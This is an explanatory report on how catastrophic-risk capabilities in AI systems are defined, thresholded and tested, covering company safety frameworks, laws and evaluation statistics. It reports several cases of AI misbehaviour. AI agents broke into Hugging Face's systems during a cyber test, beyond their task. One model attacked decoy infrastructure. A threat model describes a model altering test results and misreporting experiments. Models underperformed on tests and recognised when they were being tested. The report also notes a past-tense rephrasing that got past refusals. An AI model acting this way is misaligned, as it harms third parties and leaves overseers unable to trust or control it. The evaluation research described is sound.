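# Defining and Detecting Catastrophic-Risk Capabilities in AI Systems: The Science and How to Fund It

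## What a catastrophic-risk capability is and what tests for one are used for

A catastrophic-risk capability is something an AI system can do that could make harm on a very large scale possible or easier to cause. Developers and governments test mainly for the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to attack computer systems, and to work for long stretches without human direction. The results inform decisions such as whether a company releases a model, to whom, and how tightly it guards the model in the meantime.

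On 1 September 2026, for example, OpenAI rated a new model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity. This is the higher of two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company will respond as its models grow more capable. No earlier OpenAI model had reached it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction.

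Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, and in both cases it combined previously unknown flaws into a working attack.

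This is strong evidence of skill, but it is not enough by itself to classify the model as "Critical". The framework refers to "many" hardened systems and no human intervention, while the published account describes expert-led assessments involving one browser and one operating system. OpenAI therefore had to use judgement to classify its own product as "Critical". It also judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release, and it released the model on 3 September with the most advanced cyber functions limited to a small group of testers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

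### The basic terms

A capability is something an AI system can do when someone makes a skilled effort to get it to. A chatbot that turns a Polish tenancy agreement into good English when given a clear request has that capability, even if a careless request produces a poor translation. The effort to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and it includes better prompts, software tools, more computing time and further training. OpenAI took this approach when it measured Astra's cyber scores with the access it plans to give security defenders, rather than with the settings ordinary users get.

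Propensity is what a system tends to do when nobody is pushing it towards that behaviour. A chatbot that can count syllables may still praise a haiku with the wrong number, without mentioning the mistake, because it tends to flatter. Capability and propensity can move in opposite directions, as they apparently did with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a simulated version of the test with decoy targets, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did, although it was the more capable attacker. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main safety document for the model, that the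 absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

A safeguard is a measure that stops a capability from being used for harm, such as training a chatbot to refuse a request for help with a burglary, or a filter that blocks the answer. A vulnerability is a weakness in the model or its safeguards that lets the harmful behaviour through. For example, some chatbots that refuse a harmful request have complied when the user put it in the past tense. On OpenAI's set of cyber requests designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would still have to catch the roughly one request in twelve that Astra did not refuse.

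An evaluation is the whole process of testing a system, including the tasks, conditions, scoring and report. It is like a driving test, where the result depends on the candidate but also on the route, the weather, the examiner's marking sheet and the number of faults allowed.

"Catastrophic" is the least precise of these words, and people don't agree on where serious harm becomes catastrophic. It usually refers to harm to very many people at once, for example from a weapon that causes mass casualties or an attack that disables critical infrastructure. Companies' safety frameworks use it, or the similar word "severe", mostly without numbers. Bengio and colleagues point out that these frameworks typically set no explicit quantitative limit on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. They also note that the frameworks put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and non-consensual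 sexual images. Some of these harms are already widespread, but they mostly fall outside the usual meaning of "catastrophic".

### From a possible harm to a decision

A test score alone isn't enough to decide what action to take. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the steps from a score to an action, and each step requires a different kind of knowledge.

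Suppose the harm is that someone with little training makes and releases a biological weapon. Analysts first write a threat model, a description of who could cause the harm, by what steps, and where AI would change the odds. They need people who understand the biology and the likely offenders, and much of this knowledge is secret. They also need to know about conditions outside the AI system. A chatbot with a virologist's knowledge adds less danger if its user still cannot obtain the materials, and Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how much such barriers hold people back.

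Once a company or government has a threat model, it can set a capability threshold, a stated level of capability at which stronger safeguards or other actions are due. In this example, the threshold might be the point at which a model can meaningfully help novices build the weapon. Setting it requires knowing which obstacles stop would-be attackers today, because a capability that removes one of them matters far more than one that duplicates a search engine. It also requires deciding how much risk to tolerate, which cannot be settled by experiment. This is one reason the AI Security Institute thinks governments have a significant role in setting thresholds.

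Evaluators then have to build a test. Asking a model to help make a real weapon would itself be dangerous, so they use a stand-in, such as harmless laboratory work that draws on similar skills, and they have to show that success on it tracks the ability they care about. This requires skill in measurement as well as biology. If the threat model concerns a novice, for example, the AI Security Institute suggests taking the test prompts from recordings of real novices, since an expert would ask better questions. Evaluators also usually have little time. The institute describes a pilot scheme that starts with a few days of automated tests. Worrying or surprising results lead to one or two weeks of hands-on work, and sometimes to several weeks of probing by experts and trials with human participants.

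The next step is to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. This requires knowing how much better the model might do with more elicitation, and whether the tasks covered the whole threat model. In the institute's experience, performance varies greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area does not rule out danger in the others. The institute eventually wants to define in advance which results count as crossing a threshold, which would leave less room for argument once a valuable product is waiting for release.

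The resulting action might be a filter, a restriction on access, tighter security around the model or a halt to development. Choosing among these requires evidence about how well safeguards work and what drawbacks they have. OpenAI expects Astra's protections to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work by the security defenders it most wants to help.

If the threat model at the start of this process misses the step where AI helps most, even a well-run test will measure the wrong thing, and the safeguards will go in the wrong place.

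### Ruling in and ruling out

Ruling a capability in means giving strong evidence that a model has it, and ruling it out means giving strong evidence that the model lacks it. Ruling out is usually much harder. A single well-documented success can show that a model is able to do a task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, a new tool or more computing time.

Astra went through both stages. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that early results were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level, although it had not finished its assessment. On that basis alone, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, meaning a system that takes actions on its own. Twenty-five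 days later, with more evidence, it ruled the capability in.

Whether a decision-maker needs to rule a capability in or rule it out depends on what they want to do. A company that wants to release a model without extra safeguards should be able to rule the danger out. A regulator that wants to block a release over the company's objections will probably need to rule it in, since the company is likely to contest weaker evidence. Often neither is possible. In 2025, several developers could not exclude the possibility that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. This approach will place restrictions on some models that do not need them. But if OpenAI had waited until it could rule the capability in, it would have spent those 25 days working on Astra under looser controls.

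### How the field came to ask for a science of evaluation

Companies promised to act on the results of such tests while the testing methods were still new. The UK institute began building its team in November 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework a month later. In May 2024, 16 developers meeting in Seoul signed voluntary commitments to publish their own frameworks.

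Apollo Research, which itself tests AI models, had objected to this in January 2024. Its *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* argued that test results were not yet reliable enough for the ways companies and future laws were about to use them, especially if a developer went to court over a decision that cost it money. Apollo's main worry was that scores changed too easily. With some open-source models, subtle changes in the formatting of a prompt had shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The best possible score was also hard to determine. Google's Gemini Ultra took the record on a well-known knowledge test with the help of a new prompting technique. Within days, Microsoft used another technique to put the older GPT-4 narrowly back in front, which would have made any earlier claim about the most GPT-4 could do out of date.

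Apollo Research compared this with the testing of shoes, which manufacturers bend repeatedly to check for wear, and with the far stricter testing of aircraft. Aviation took decades to get from pilots trying to stay in the air to safety standards backed by statistics. Apollo wanted researchers to study whether AI tests measure the right quantity and how far to trust the results. It thought a mature field might be able to state that a bad outcome has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring under normal use.

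Two years later, computer scientists still could not offer robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, according to Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025. They describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Part of the gap arises because some tests do not measure what they are meant to, as when a model picks the right multiple-choice answer through a shortcut. Other problems appear only in use. In one study, language models that researchers had trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

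Tests often overstate how useful a model will be in ordinary work, which is messier than a benchmark. For dangerous capabilities, the greater worry is that tests will understate them. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability. In September 2026, after the report's cut-off date, OpenAI still listed evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is probably being tested) among the limitations of its findings about Astra.

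Companies and governments have to make decisions before reliable evidence about dangerous capabilities is available, and either acting on weak evidence or waiting for better evidence can be a mistake. This raises three questions. Why does reliable knowledge about these capabilities come so slowly when models change within months? Which research would speed it up most? And how does funding that research over many years compare with the policy measures that governments and companies could take now?

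## How a possible harm is turned into a capability threshold

A capability threshold is only as good as the threat model behind it. Analysts build a threat model in five steps, which the made-up case below illustrates.

Suppose the harm is an attack on a city's water supply through the water company's computers. The analysts first pick an actor, such as a gang of six criminals who can run other people's hacking software but can't find new security flaws. The choice of actor matters because an intelligence agency with hundreds of specialists already has most of what a chatbot could offer. The analysts then state the gang's goal, which is to cut off the water for a week and demand a ransom. Next they list what the gang must do to succeed: enter the company's network, reach the machines that run the pumps, work out how to stop the pumps, stay unnoticed, and keep the engineers from restoring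 the supply. They then look for the step that holds such gangs back today, which might be working out how to stop the pumps. Finally, they ask how an AI system would change the gang's odds of success, especially at that step.

The actor can also be the AI system itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a model that corrupts the company's research, for instance by altering test results or giving researchers misleading accounts of experiments. This might look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm, but it could weaken the safety measures for later models. Automated checks and human review constrain the model, so analysts have to ask whether it could get past them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents in his newsletter, thezvi, cares more about these threats than about any others in the card.

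### A worked example

Analysts can turn a threat model into a rough estimate of expected harm:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage from a success

AI could raise any of the three, by tempting more gangs to try, helping more of them succeed, or making each success more destructive.

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose gangs make 100 attempts a year, and each success does $1 billion of damage. A gang has a 0.3 chance of getting through each of the five steps, and success at one step doesn't affect the chances at the next. The chance of getting through all five is therefore 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If an AI system raises the chance at one step to 0.9, the overall chance triples. The table also shows what happens if one of the other steps is much harder, with a chance of 0.01.

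| Chances at the five steps | Chance of overall success | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.3 | 0.00243 | $243 million |
| One raised to 0.9, four at 0.3 | 0.00729 | $729 million |
| Four at 0.3, one at 0.01 | 0.000081 | $8.1 million |
| One raised to 0.9, three at 0.3, one at 0.01 | 0.000243 | $24.3 million |
| All raised to 0.6 | 0.07776 | $7.8 billion |

With the hard step in place, the AI system's help still triples the overall chance of success, but only to about 0.0002. Expected damage rises by about $16 million a year, compared with $486 million without the hard step. A test of the step where the AI helped would show the same improvement in both cases, from 0.3 to 0.9, although the added harm differs by a factor of 30. To interpret that test, evaluators need at least a rough idea of the chance of success at each of the other four steps.

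Raising a step's success rate from 0.3 to 1 would only slightly more than triple the total, while raising the rate at the step with 0.01 to 1 would multiply it by 100. This is why Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research, asked grant applicants for tests built around the critical bottlenecks in a threat model. It preferred tests of cyberattack skill to tests of general programming, and preferred tests of the bottlenecks within a cyberattack to both.

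Testing only one bottleneck can understate how much an AI system raises the risk, as the last row of the table shows. If the system doubles the chance of success at each of five steps, the overall chance becomes 32 times as high, but a test of any single step would show only a doubling. Coefficient Giving therefore also wanted cyber tests that cover an attack from beginning to end.

The steps are probably not independent either, because a gang that is good at one step tends to be good at the others. Suppose one gang in ten has a 0.9 chance of success at each step and the rest have a chance of about 0.23. The average chance at each step is still 0.3, but the average chance of overall success is about 0.06, some 25 times higher than in the first row. Multiplying the average chances can therefore make an attack look much less likely than it is.

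Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that a model's failure on a test is reassuring only if an attacker can't do without the tested task. For example, it hardly matters that a model is bad at breaking into networks if the attacker can buy a stolen password.

### The thresholds that companies use

Companies define a threshold by describing a level of capability in words, though they could in principle use a number, such as a certain increase in expected harm. The table paraphrases the main thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Anthropic's safety policy and system cards of 2026, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. The last column lists terms that leave room for judgement.

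| Threshold | What the model can do | Terms left open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | "meaningful" |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without a person | "highly dangerous" |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets | "reasonably hardened" |
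| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | "many", "hardened" |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | "strong" |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | "generation" |
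| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | "significantly" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help stronger actors, such as teams with expert support, do so with weapons whose damage could go far beyond Covid-19 | "significantly", "far beyond" |
| Anthropic, AI R&D | Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams | "dramatically" |
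| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | "severe" |
| Google DeepMind, cybersecurity | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | "high-impact", "severe" |
| Google DeepMind, AI R&D automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | "about the same" |

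OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* classes a capability as High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and as Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

These thresholds may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI still used the names High and Critical when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026.

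Astra was OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement, while Sol did not meet it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models were also rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks. Four months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had rated none of the three GPT-5.6 models High for self-improvement.

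OpenAI assessed self-improvement with five tests. The first two required the model to find out why past research experiments had failed and to write small programs that ran faster on an OpenAI chip. The later three required it to train a small language model in less time, improve an already trained model on a fixed budget, and compete in machine-learning contests. These tasks are plausibly part of a research engineer's job, but the threshold concerns the effect on every researcher in the company, which none of the tests measures directly. thezvi considers the tests too limited to give a full picture, but good enough when combined with what OpenAI's staff have learned from using the model. If that is right, outsiders can't fully check the rating, because they lack that experience.

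### Which words carry a number

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* from December 2023, used the same dollar range but gave no number for casualties, referring only to the severe harm or death of "many individuals". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, notes that definitions of catastrophic risk vary and offers thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage as one possibility.

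A few of the capability thresholds also contain something measurable. OpenAI gives a number, "a fifth of the time", and its 2021 and 2024 baselines at least fix the point of comparison, so its thresholds don't rise as people get used to better tools.

In most cases, whether a capability crosses the threshold depends on a word with no number attached. In the worked example, the AI system raised a gang's chance of success from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 140. Someone could call this meaningful because the chance roughly tripled, or trivial because more than 99 attempts in 100 still fail. OpenAI's "meaningful" and Anthropic's "significantly" fit both readings. Google DeepMind's reference to expected harm is better in this respect, because it requires the company to consider the number of attempts and the damage as well as skill. But it is also harder to apply, because nobody has good figures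 for how many people would attempt such an attack.

Choosing a numerical threshold would still take judgement. But if a company set its threshold at "a doubling of novices' success rate", a trial comparing novices with and without AI help could prove it wrong about whether its model had reached that threshold. Proving it wrong would be much harder if the threshold depended on the word "meaningful".

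### How the law defines catastrophe

Lawmakers have also had to define catastrophe. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

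New York's legislature set a different threshold for harm when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The act defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

The European Union's AI Act uses the broader term "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the act, lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Neither the definition nor the list specifies a number of deaths or a sum of money.

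These definitions can lead to different answers about the same event. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model that seriously injured 60 people would qualify as catastrophic under California's definition but fall far short of OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". OpenAI's threshold for economic damage is more than a hundred times California's. The European list includes manipulation, but OpenAI decided in 2025 to handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework. A company could therefore apply its own framework perfectly and still overlook risks that the law covers.

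### How specific the frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of company frameworks. It comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risks, and scores 12 developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them.

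Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors. Copying would help least with risk analysis, where the combined best practices scored only 39%, compared with 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance rules from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risks don't exist yet. If so, better thresholds will depend partly on new research.

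Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance, meaning the greatest risk it is willing to accept. The assessment requires a risk tolerance to include both a severity and a probability. OpenAI puts numbers on severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, but this gives only the severity. Unless a company also states how likely such an outcome may be before it has to act, nobody can work out whether a given safeguard is sufficient.

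Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often avoided firm commitments. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly states that an internal advisory group "may" review the company's safety determinations.

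The assessment covers what the companies promised in writing, and a company can do more or less than it promises, so the low scores don't mean that the companies are careless in practice. The assessment also gives credit for having a commitment, regardless of its quality, and scoring involves judgement. Siméon Campos, a co-author, had helped develop the approach to risk management that the companies were scored against, so someone with another view of good practice might have ranked them differently. The finding on risk tolerance is harder to attribute to these limitations because it holds for all 12 companies.

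Vague wording now has legal consequences too. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

### Which capabilities deserve a threshold

Companies can't prepare for every conceivable danger, so they need a way to choose. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the organisation that became Coefficient Giving, proposed criteria for identifying tripwire capabilities, whose arrival should set off strong protective measures. Such a capability should fit a plausible threat model, be able to cause very great damage without those measures, and be one that might arrive fairly soon. It should also be described clearly enough to guide the design of tests, and the protective measures should be difficult enough to require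 preparation.

The least obvious requirement is that the measures be difficult. If a company could deal with a danger quickly, it could wait for the danger to appear. But protecting a model against theft by a foreign state may take years, so the company needs to know well beforehand which capability would make that protection necessary.

OpenAI selects the risks it tracks in a similar way. Each must be plausible, measurable, severe, and either immediate or impossible to undo. It must also be "net new", meaning that AI adds to the danger that already exists. Companies seem to care a lot about this last criterion. Painter (2025), the policy director of METR, reports in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that many of them ask METR whether tests measure an increase in risk or only show what an attacker could already do with a search engine.

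Coefficient Giving drew on Karnofsky's priorities when choosing which tests to fund. It asked for tests of whether AI systems can do AI research, carry out cyberattacks, quickly master unfamiliar competitive environments, and have skills that could undermine human oversight. Biological weapons, the usual example in discussions of thresholds, were not on this list, but Coefficient Giving was open to tests of other capabilities if a specific threat model showed they were necessary for a catastrophe.

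### Whether rough lines are worth having

One common objection to thresholds is that they are arbitrary. No distinct change marks the point where help becomes "meaningful", and two sensible people could place the line far apart. The safeguards that a threshold is supposed to trigger have the same problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, calls the company's standard for High safeguards "super vague" and says it is unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

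The other objection is that thresholds cover only the dangers someone has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers, with enough help from experts, might eventually be able to list the routes to harm that human attackers would find. They see no way to do this for AI systems that act on their own, which may notice routes that people do not. Developers also have to assume that warning signs will appear early enough to act on, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can yet predict how long before the danger the signs will appear, or whether they will appear before it at all. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's first version, makes the related complaint that a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching the Critical level in any category.

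Defenders of thresholds reply that even a rough threshold makes planning possible. According to Painter, people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on what to do if a certain capability appears. Someone who thinks the danger is far off loses little by committing to such a plan, since they have to act only if they are wrong. He has also seen such policies lead companies to hire more security and safety staff, because managers realise that missing safeguards could delay a new model.

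OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports this reply. OpenAI describes its framework as a guide for planning its response as capabilities emerge, and it published the first version well before its models came close to the dangerous levels. When it could not rule out in August that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, it did not have to invent a threshold for stricter controls during testing, although the one it already had was vague.

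Even if capability thresholds are arbitrary, they are useful because they help companies plan. Speed limits are arbitrary too, but a limit of 50 is more useful than an instruction to drive sensibly. However, a speed limit is a number that drivers don't get to interpret, while a rough capability threshold leaves companies room for interpretation. It helps a company that wants to prepare, but does much less to restrain one that doesn't.

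A capability threshold is less effective against unforeseen threats. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber test in July 2026, the company had not yet rated any model Critical for cybersecurity. The threshold was meant to identify models with exceptional attacking skill, but the incident happened because less skilled agents did something nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI afterwards cut its training systems off from the internet and extended its monitoring to all internal uses of its models that involve tools. These measures would have been useful before the incident, whether or not the models had reached the threshold.

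Companies can reduce this weakness without abandoning thresholds. They could look for dangers outside the usual categories, for example by letting experts explore a model without a fixed list of tasks. However, Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify unknown risks. A threshold for AI research also offers some protection. Painter argues that once a model can improve AI systems by itself, it becomes hard to rule out any other dangerous capability, including unlisted ones. More levels might also help. OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels in 2025, and *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another commentary, argues that these levels had made it easier to compare the capabilities of different models.

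Thresholds are also harder to apply when a competitor crosses them first. Painter describes an early proposal that would let a company continue past its own threshold if it believed that the risk from AI was already intolerably high and that stopping would make things worse. The company would then have to notify the authorities, call for state intervention, and tell its staff and the public that the danger was no longer hypothetical. This exception is reasonable in principle, since one company stopping does little to reduce the risk if equally dangerous models are already available. But it also gives every company a reason to conclude that its rivals are dangerous, so the duty to notify and explain would have to be strict.

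### Why some threat models stay secret

A good threat model identifies the step that stops attackers today and explains how AI could help them past it. Defenders need this information, but an attacker could use it as a plan. Some threat models also draw on secret intelligence about what particular groups have tried and where they failed. Governments can't publish that intelligence without revealing how they got it.

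Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, except where this would alert malicious actors to new methods. They also want outside experts to review the reasoning. Where publication would be dangerous, a developer could show the full threat model to reviewers with security clearance and publish only the type of actor, the scale of the harm and the reviewers' verdict.

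Secrecy prevents the public from judging whether the analysts have found the right bottleneck. In the worked example, the same test result meant an extra $486 million or an extra $16 million in expected damage, depending on the odds at a step the test didn't cover. A company that keeps those odds secret is asking the public to trust its interpretation of the result. Even published material gets little scrutiny unless outside specialists study it, and Painter has called for much more peer review of dangerous-capability tests and of how companies interpret them.

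## How task-based tests measure capability

Once analysts decide which step in a threat model matters most, evaluators need to find out whether an AI system can do it. They usually give the system tasks and count how many it completes. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest cyber test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The test illustrates each stage of the method, from choosing a task to drawing a conclusion about risk.

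### One test from start to finish

The threat in this case is an AI system that breaks into a well-protected company without human help. Trying this on a real company would be a crime, so AISI built a cyber range, a network made for practice attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network as that of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped AISI build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. AISI had planted a route for attackers in earlier ranges. The new range, Zero Energy, had no such route, so a model had to find a way in that the range's designers hadn't planned.

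Evaluators then decide which tools and how much computing time the model gets. In AISI's test, each model controlled a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but had no password. AISI told it only the goal. AISI disabled the models' safeguards because a refusal would have hidden the capability it wanted to measure. A model that can work for longer can try more approaches. The median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

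Scoring was simple because recovering the scrambled record of one administrator's password proved that a model had met the goal of taking administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Many tasks have no such clear result, so a person or another model has to mark the answers, which leaves more room for disagreement.

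A human baseline makes a score easier to interpret, but the comparison depends heavily on which people the evaluators choose. In November 2025, Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, gave the same challenges to human-only teams and to teams that used AI. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams across the whole field, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. One human-only team completed all 36 challenges, while the best team with AI completed 32.

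Finally, evaluators have to infer from the score how a system would perform outside the test. AISI wanted to know about real companies, so Zero Energy is useful only if success there is evidence of likely success elsewhere.

### Whether a test measures the right capability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capability it is meant to measure. A spelling test has low construct validity as a test of essay writing, even if its marks are accurate, because a good speller can still write a poor essay.

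AI tests often have this problem. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review by Bean and colleagues, examined 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to see how researchers handled construct validity in their benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. It warns that weak links between the tasks and the ability of interest can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and to policies that lack solid evidence. The review includes a checklist for people who build benchmarks, though it acknowledges that good practices are hard to define.

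A test of dangerous capability can have low construct validity because it leaves out part of the job. Questions about virology, for example, test what a model knows, but someone in a laboratory also has to work out why an experiment went wrong. A test can also demand an irrelevant skill. A model that understands network attacks may fail because it can't operate the clumsy software the test requires. And if the answer to a hacking test is available online, a model may pass by searching for it.

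One way to check construct validity is to see whether people or models with high scores also do well at the real activity. Employers can compare scores on a hiring test with how the recruits perform a year later. Evaluators mostly can't make this comparison for weapons or large cyberattacks, so they have to argue from the content of the tasks, which makes the threat model even more important.

### How much a score could be off by chance

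Even a valid test gives a noisy result, since another set of tasks of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score. If a model completes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A rough 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. Suppose a model completes three tasks out of five, for a score of 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), or about 0.22, so the margin is 43 percentage points either way. This puts the upper end at an impossible 103%, because the formula works badly for so few tasks. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 23% to 88%. Both ranges are too wide to tell us much about the model. With 500 tasks and the same score, the margin would be about 4 points. Halving a margin takes four times as many tasks, so precision gets expensive when each task requires weeks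 of expert work.

The formula also assumes that success on one task tells you nothing about success on the next. Suppose a test has 100 tasks in ten groups of ten, and each group concerns the same piece of software. A model that understands the software will probably do well on the whole group. A common approximation for the effective number of tasks is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 100 tasks are worth only about 18 independent ones, and the margin on a score of 60% grows from about 10 points to about 23. If a model always solves either all or none of a group, the 100 tasks are worth ten, and the margin is 30 points.

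*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Miller, introduced the method that evaluators now use for this problem, which adapts clustered standard errors, an established statistical tool for related observations, to tests of language models. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, cites Miller's finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the simple ones researchers usually report. It adds that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

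Testing models on the same tasks can reduce the uncertainty in comparing them. Suppose model A completes 120 of 200 tasks and model B completes 130. If the models took different tasks, the margin of error on the 5-point difference would be about 9.5 points, so B's lead could easily be luck. If they took the same tasks and disagreed on only 14, with B ahead on 12 and A on 2, the margin would fall to about 3.6 points, and B would probably be better. This calculation requires each model's result on every task, so evaluators need to keep those results, and a reader who sees only the two totals can't do it.

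The simple formula fails for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12, where it gives a margin of zero. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20, so the result is compatible with any true rate from 78% upwards. This range applies only to success on Zero Energy. All 12 runs used the same network, so they count as a single group when estimating success on company networks in general. Another hundred runs would have made the estimate for that network more precise, but they would still have covered only one network.

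### Measuring capability in hours of human work

Tests also go out of date. When models reach nearly full marks, evaluators replace the test with a harder one, and the new scores aren't comparable with the old. METR tried to solve this by measuring the difficulty of every task on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, mostly in software and AI research. The easiest take a person 1 to 30 seconds, while the hardest keep experts busy for eight hours.

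METR then runs a model on all the tasks and fits a curve for how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

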